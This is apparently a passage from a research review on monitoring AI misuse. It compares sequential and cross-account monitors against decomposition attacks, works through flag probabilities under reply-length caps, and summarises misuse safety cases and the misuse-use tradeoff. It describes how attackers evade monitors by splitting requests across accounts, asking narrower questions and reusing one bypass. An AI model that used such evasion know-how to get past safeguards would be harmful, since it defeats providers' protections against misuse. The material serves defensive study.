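| Requests and tool results so far (a 2025 sequential monitor) | 94.4 | 13.6 | – | – |

On split tasks, the sequential monitor from 2025 flagged nearly as many transcripts as the best alternative, but only about one in seven at the right time. Almost all the badly timed flags came too early, often during preparatory steps. The monitor that judged the combined purpose of the tasks usually flagged the user's message just before the agent committed to anything. If those slightly early flags are counted as well timed, it did about as well as the monitor that judged the agent's actions.

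An early flag gives a human reviewer more time if all it does is alert them, but if it automatically ends the session, the provider cuts people off before they have done anything wrong. In both cases, an early flag is easier to defend than a late one, so the timely figures understate how useful these monitors could be for catching people who split up their requests.

Other features of the test also inflate the monitors' scores. The researchers chose the best threshold for timely flags on the same transcripts they used for scoring. When they fixed it beforehand, the share of timely flags on split tasks fell by about 12 percentage points on average. One model wrote all the agents' messages and tool results, and other models marked where each harm window opened in the split tasks. In a check of 40 transcripts, two models chose exactly the same message as the start of the window only 67.5% of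 the time.

The 10% limit on false alarms would be far too high for automatic blocking. Suppose one conversation in 1,000 is harmful, and a monitor catches 95.6% of those but also flags 10% of the harmless ones. Only about one in 105 flagged conversations would then be harmful.

The monitors also flagged transcripts in which the agent did no harm. The researchers made versions of the harmful transcripts in which the agent refused at the first harmful step. With most of the models tested, monitors meant to judge the agent's actions still flagged 28% to 48% of these. Such flags may help a provider that wants to identify dangerous users, since the user did ask for something harmful, but they are false alarms for a provider that wants to stop only harmful actions.

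### Comparing separate accounts

A sequential monitor, such as the per-user monitor that Brown and colleagues tested in 2025, works only if it can link requests from the same person. *Stateful Online Monitoring Catches Distributed Agent Attacks* (Brown, Bhargav and colleagues, 2026) describes a monitor, built by some of the same researchers, that looks for related requests across accounts. In this system, an ordinary monitor first scores how suspicious each request is. The system then groups the request with similar ones from any account. If a group accumulates enough suspicious material, a language model reviews the most suspicious items together and decides whether to block the latest request. Most requests never reach this last stage, so about 99% of traffic has almost no extra delay.

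The researchers spread cyberattacks over several accounts and hid them among ordinary coding and web conversations. With ten harmless conversations for every harmful one, the new monitor caught 81% to 87% of the attacks while interrupting 2.4% to 3.1% of harmless conversations. A standard monitor caught 75% while interrupting 2.7%. When the ratio was 100 to one, the new monitor caught 66% and the standard one 55%, both at a false alarm rate of about 1.5%.

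The new monitor's advantage over the standard one shrinks as harmless traffic grows, and a popular service probably has far more than 100 harmless conversations for each harmful one. An attack also counted as caught if the monitor blocked a single harmful request, so the attacker might already have received most of the answers by then. On average, though, the new monitor stepped in about 30% earlier than the standard one.

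Six testers then tried for two months to defeat the system. The researchers found that it also caught conventional attempts to get past safeguards, because people repeated variations of the same attempt under different user names. Comparing accounts can therefore help even when nobody has split up a task.

*Decomposition Attacks Across Unlinkable Identities* (Sun, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) concludes that monitoring requests is not enough when a provider cannot tell which accounts belong together. According to the paper, an effective defence also needs something like reliable identity checks, a cost for opening new accounts or control over how people use the answers.

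### How shorter replies change the odds of a flag

If a filter flags each request independently with probability q, the chance of at least one flag in n requests is

1 − (1 − q)ⁿ

Suppose that shorter replies raise the number of requests a harmful project needs from 20 to 100, and that each request has an independent 1% chance of being flagged. The chance of at least one flag then rises from 18% to 63%. This is the best argument for combining a length cap with monitoring, because the cap may help even if the user eventually gets all the information.

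However, people who can get only short answers may ask narrower questions, which tend to look more harmless. When Brown and colleagues split dangerous questions into more pieces, a language model's internal activity on those pieces looked more like its activity on questions that models answer freely. They did not measure how much the flag rate falls as the pieces get smaller. If the rate fell from 1% to 0.2%, the chance of a flag in 100 requests would be back at 18%, and the cap would not have improved detection.

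The requests are also unlikely to be independent, because one person's questions tend to share a subject and a style. A filter that misses the first may miss the others too. In the extreme case, if it catches either all of them or none, the chance of a flag stays at 1% for any number of requests. A monitor that reads the requests together can do better, because each new one can add to the evidence.

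Spreading the requests across several accounts weakens the effect further. If the 100 requests come from five accounts, the chance of at least one flag is still 63%, but the user may lose only one account to a ban. The split matters more if the provider acts only after two flags on the same account. The provider would then act 26% of the time if all 100 requests came from one account, and about 8% of the time if they came evenly from five.

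The formula also applies to honest users. At a false alarm rate of 0.05% per request, a customer who sends 400 requests a month has an 18% chance of at least one false flag. If shorter replies force the same customer to send 2,000 requests, the chance is 63%. A provider that adds a length cap may therefore have to treat single flags more leniently, which would reduce the cap's benefit.

### From effort to expected harm

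Whether a longer, riskier process prevents harm depends on how many people would give up. Developers can address this in a safety case, which is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a particular use. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025), from Google DeepMind, describes two kinds of safety case for misuse. A developer can argue that its model is not capable enough to be dangerous or, if the model is that capable, that specific protections keep the risk tolerably low.

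Clymer, Weinbaum and colleagues (2025), in *An Example Safety Case for Safeguards Against Misuse*, work through the second kind for an imaginary company. Experts first write a set of harmful requests that represents what a malicious beginner would need. Paid testers then try to get the requests answered, and the company records how many each tester has succeeded with after a given time. It grades each answer from 0 (no help) to 1 (as helpful as the unprotected model's answer). A length cap could lower these grades or force testers to collect each answer in several parts.

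The company then estimates yearly harm:

expected harm = attempts per year × damage per success × average chance of success

The average depends on how long people are willing to keep trying. If an attempt needs r answers and a person can use Q of them a day, it takes r/Q days with an unprotected model. Safeguards add the time needed to get past them, E(r), so the attempt takes

r/Q + E(r)

days for the same chance of success. The company also estimates the harm that would occur if its model did not exist, and subtracts it. What remains is the model's uplift, expressed as expected harm.

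Suppose a project needs 20 answers, a person can use two a day, and getting past the safeguards takes an extra half day per answer. The project then takes 20 days. If a length cap raises the number of answers needed to 100 and nothing else changes, the project takes 100 days. If 40% of the people who try would persist for 20 days but only 10% for 100 days, the cap reduces the expected number of successes by three quarters.

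That example probably exaggerates the benefit, because someone who can use two long answers a day can perhaps use ten short ones, and the project would then take 60 days. And if a single method of getting past the safeguards works for every request, the time the safeguards add hardly depends on the number of answers. If finding that method takes ten days, the project would take 20 days with or without the cap.

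Clymer and colleagues assume that people make the same requests they would make to an unprotected model, in the same order, and make a fixed number each day. A length cap could change all three, so a company would have to repeat the tests with the cap in place instead of adjusting the old results.

The calculation counts bans as lost time. During the main test, the company does not ban the testers, but tells them when it would have done so and adds time to their totals. A separate team measures how long it takes to get a new account despite the identity checks. In the earlier illustration, a 1% flag rate produces an average of 0.2 flags over 20 requests and one flag over 100. If every flag led to a ban that delayed the work by five days, bans would add an average of one day to the shorter project and five to the longer one, so the longer project's 63% chance of at least one flag can mean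 only a short delay.

Slower attempts also give the hypothetical company more time to react when a safeguard fails. The company promises to fix such failures, or restrict access, within a month. In one simulation, the risk passed the acceptable level three months after the safeguards stopped working altogether. This result depends on example numbers, and Clymer and colleagues call their calculation a toy model with highly uncertain inputs.

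They also acknowledge that this kind of safety case is hard to make when a few requests are enough to cause serious harm. Length caps also help least in those cases.

### What company policies and official guidance count

The risk estimate in Clymer and colleagues' example depends heavily on the number of answers obtained, but none of the imaginary company's six safeguards limits reply length or the number of requests. The six are training the model to refuse, identity checks, filters, bans, rewards for people who report weaknesses, and rapid repairs. The example follows a five-step process from the UK government's AI Security Institute, in which a developer describes its safeguards and then gathers evidence about how well they work. A developer could include a length cap in such an assessment, but would have to show how much effort the cap adds to misuse.

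Anthropic rewrote its *Responsible Scaling Policy*, which sets out its approach to severe risks, in 2026. According to *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, an analysis by the research organisation GovAI, the company promised to keep a minimum level of protection for models that reach its thresholds for chemical and biological weapons, whatever its competitors do. The analysis lists filters, access controls and security controls as parts of that protection. None of these is a cap on reply length, although access controls could include limits on use.

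OpenAI considers the level of detail in safe-completion training and repeat behaviour in enforcement. Its *Preparedness Framework v2* (2025) has an appendix of example safeguards against malicious users, but the appendix may change. Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026) reports that OpenAI is rewriting the framework because OpenAI's models are reaching or approaching the framework's most serious risk levels.

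### The cost to legitimate users

Anderljung and Hazell point out that nearly every attempt to prevent misuse also hinders good uses, and call this the "Misuse-Use Tradeoff". They propose judging a restriction by multiplying two ratios. The value ratio compares the total harm from misuse with the total benefit from use:

value ratio = (misuses / uses) × (average harm of a misuse / average value of a use)

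The targetedness ratio measures how well the restriction singles out misuse:

targetedness ratio = (% of misuses affected / % of uses affected) × (average effect on misuses / average effect on uses)

If the product is greater than 1, the restriction prevents more harm than the value it destroys.

A length cap for everyone affects all misuses and all uses, so the first part of its targetedness ratio is 1. Suppose one use in 10,000 is a misuse and the cap reduces the harm and the benefit by the same proportion. The cap is then worth having only if the average misuse does more than 10,000 times as much harm as the average use does good. If the cap removes 20% of the value of ordinary use but only 5% of the harm, because malicious users are more willing to keep asking, the threshold rises to 40,000 times.

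Anderljung and Hazell accept blunt restrictions more readily when the possible harm is very large and later measures, such as policing, are unlikely to contain it. Misuse that could kill many people might justify such restrictions, whereas a fake cover letter would not. It is hardest to judge whether a restriction is justified when the possible disaster is rare, because the average harm of a misuse then depends almost entirely on an estimate of how likely the disaster is.

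A provider can improve the ratio by restricting only some users. Anderljung and Hazell suggest judging users by their behaviour over many outputs, then investigating those who consistently produce suspicious material or reducing their access. Suppose a provider shortened replies only in conversations flagged by a monitor that catches 95.6% of harmful ones and 10% of harmless ones. If shortening affected use and misuse equally, the break-even figure would fall from 10,000 to about 1,050. Nine out of ten harmless conversations would keep full-length answers, but users whose legitimate work looks suspicious, such as virologists and security testers, would probably lose them more often than other users.
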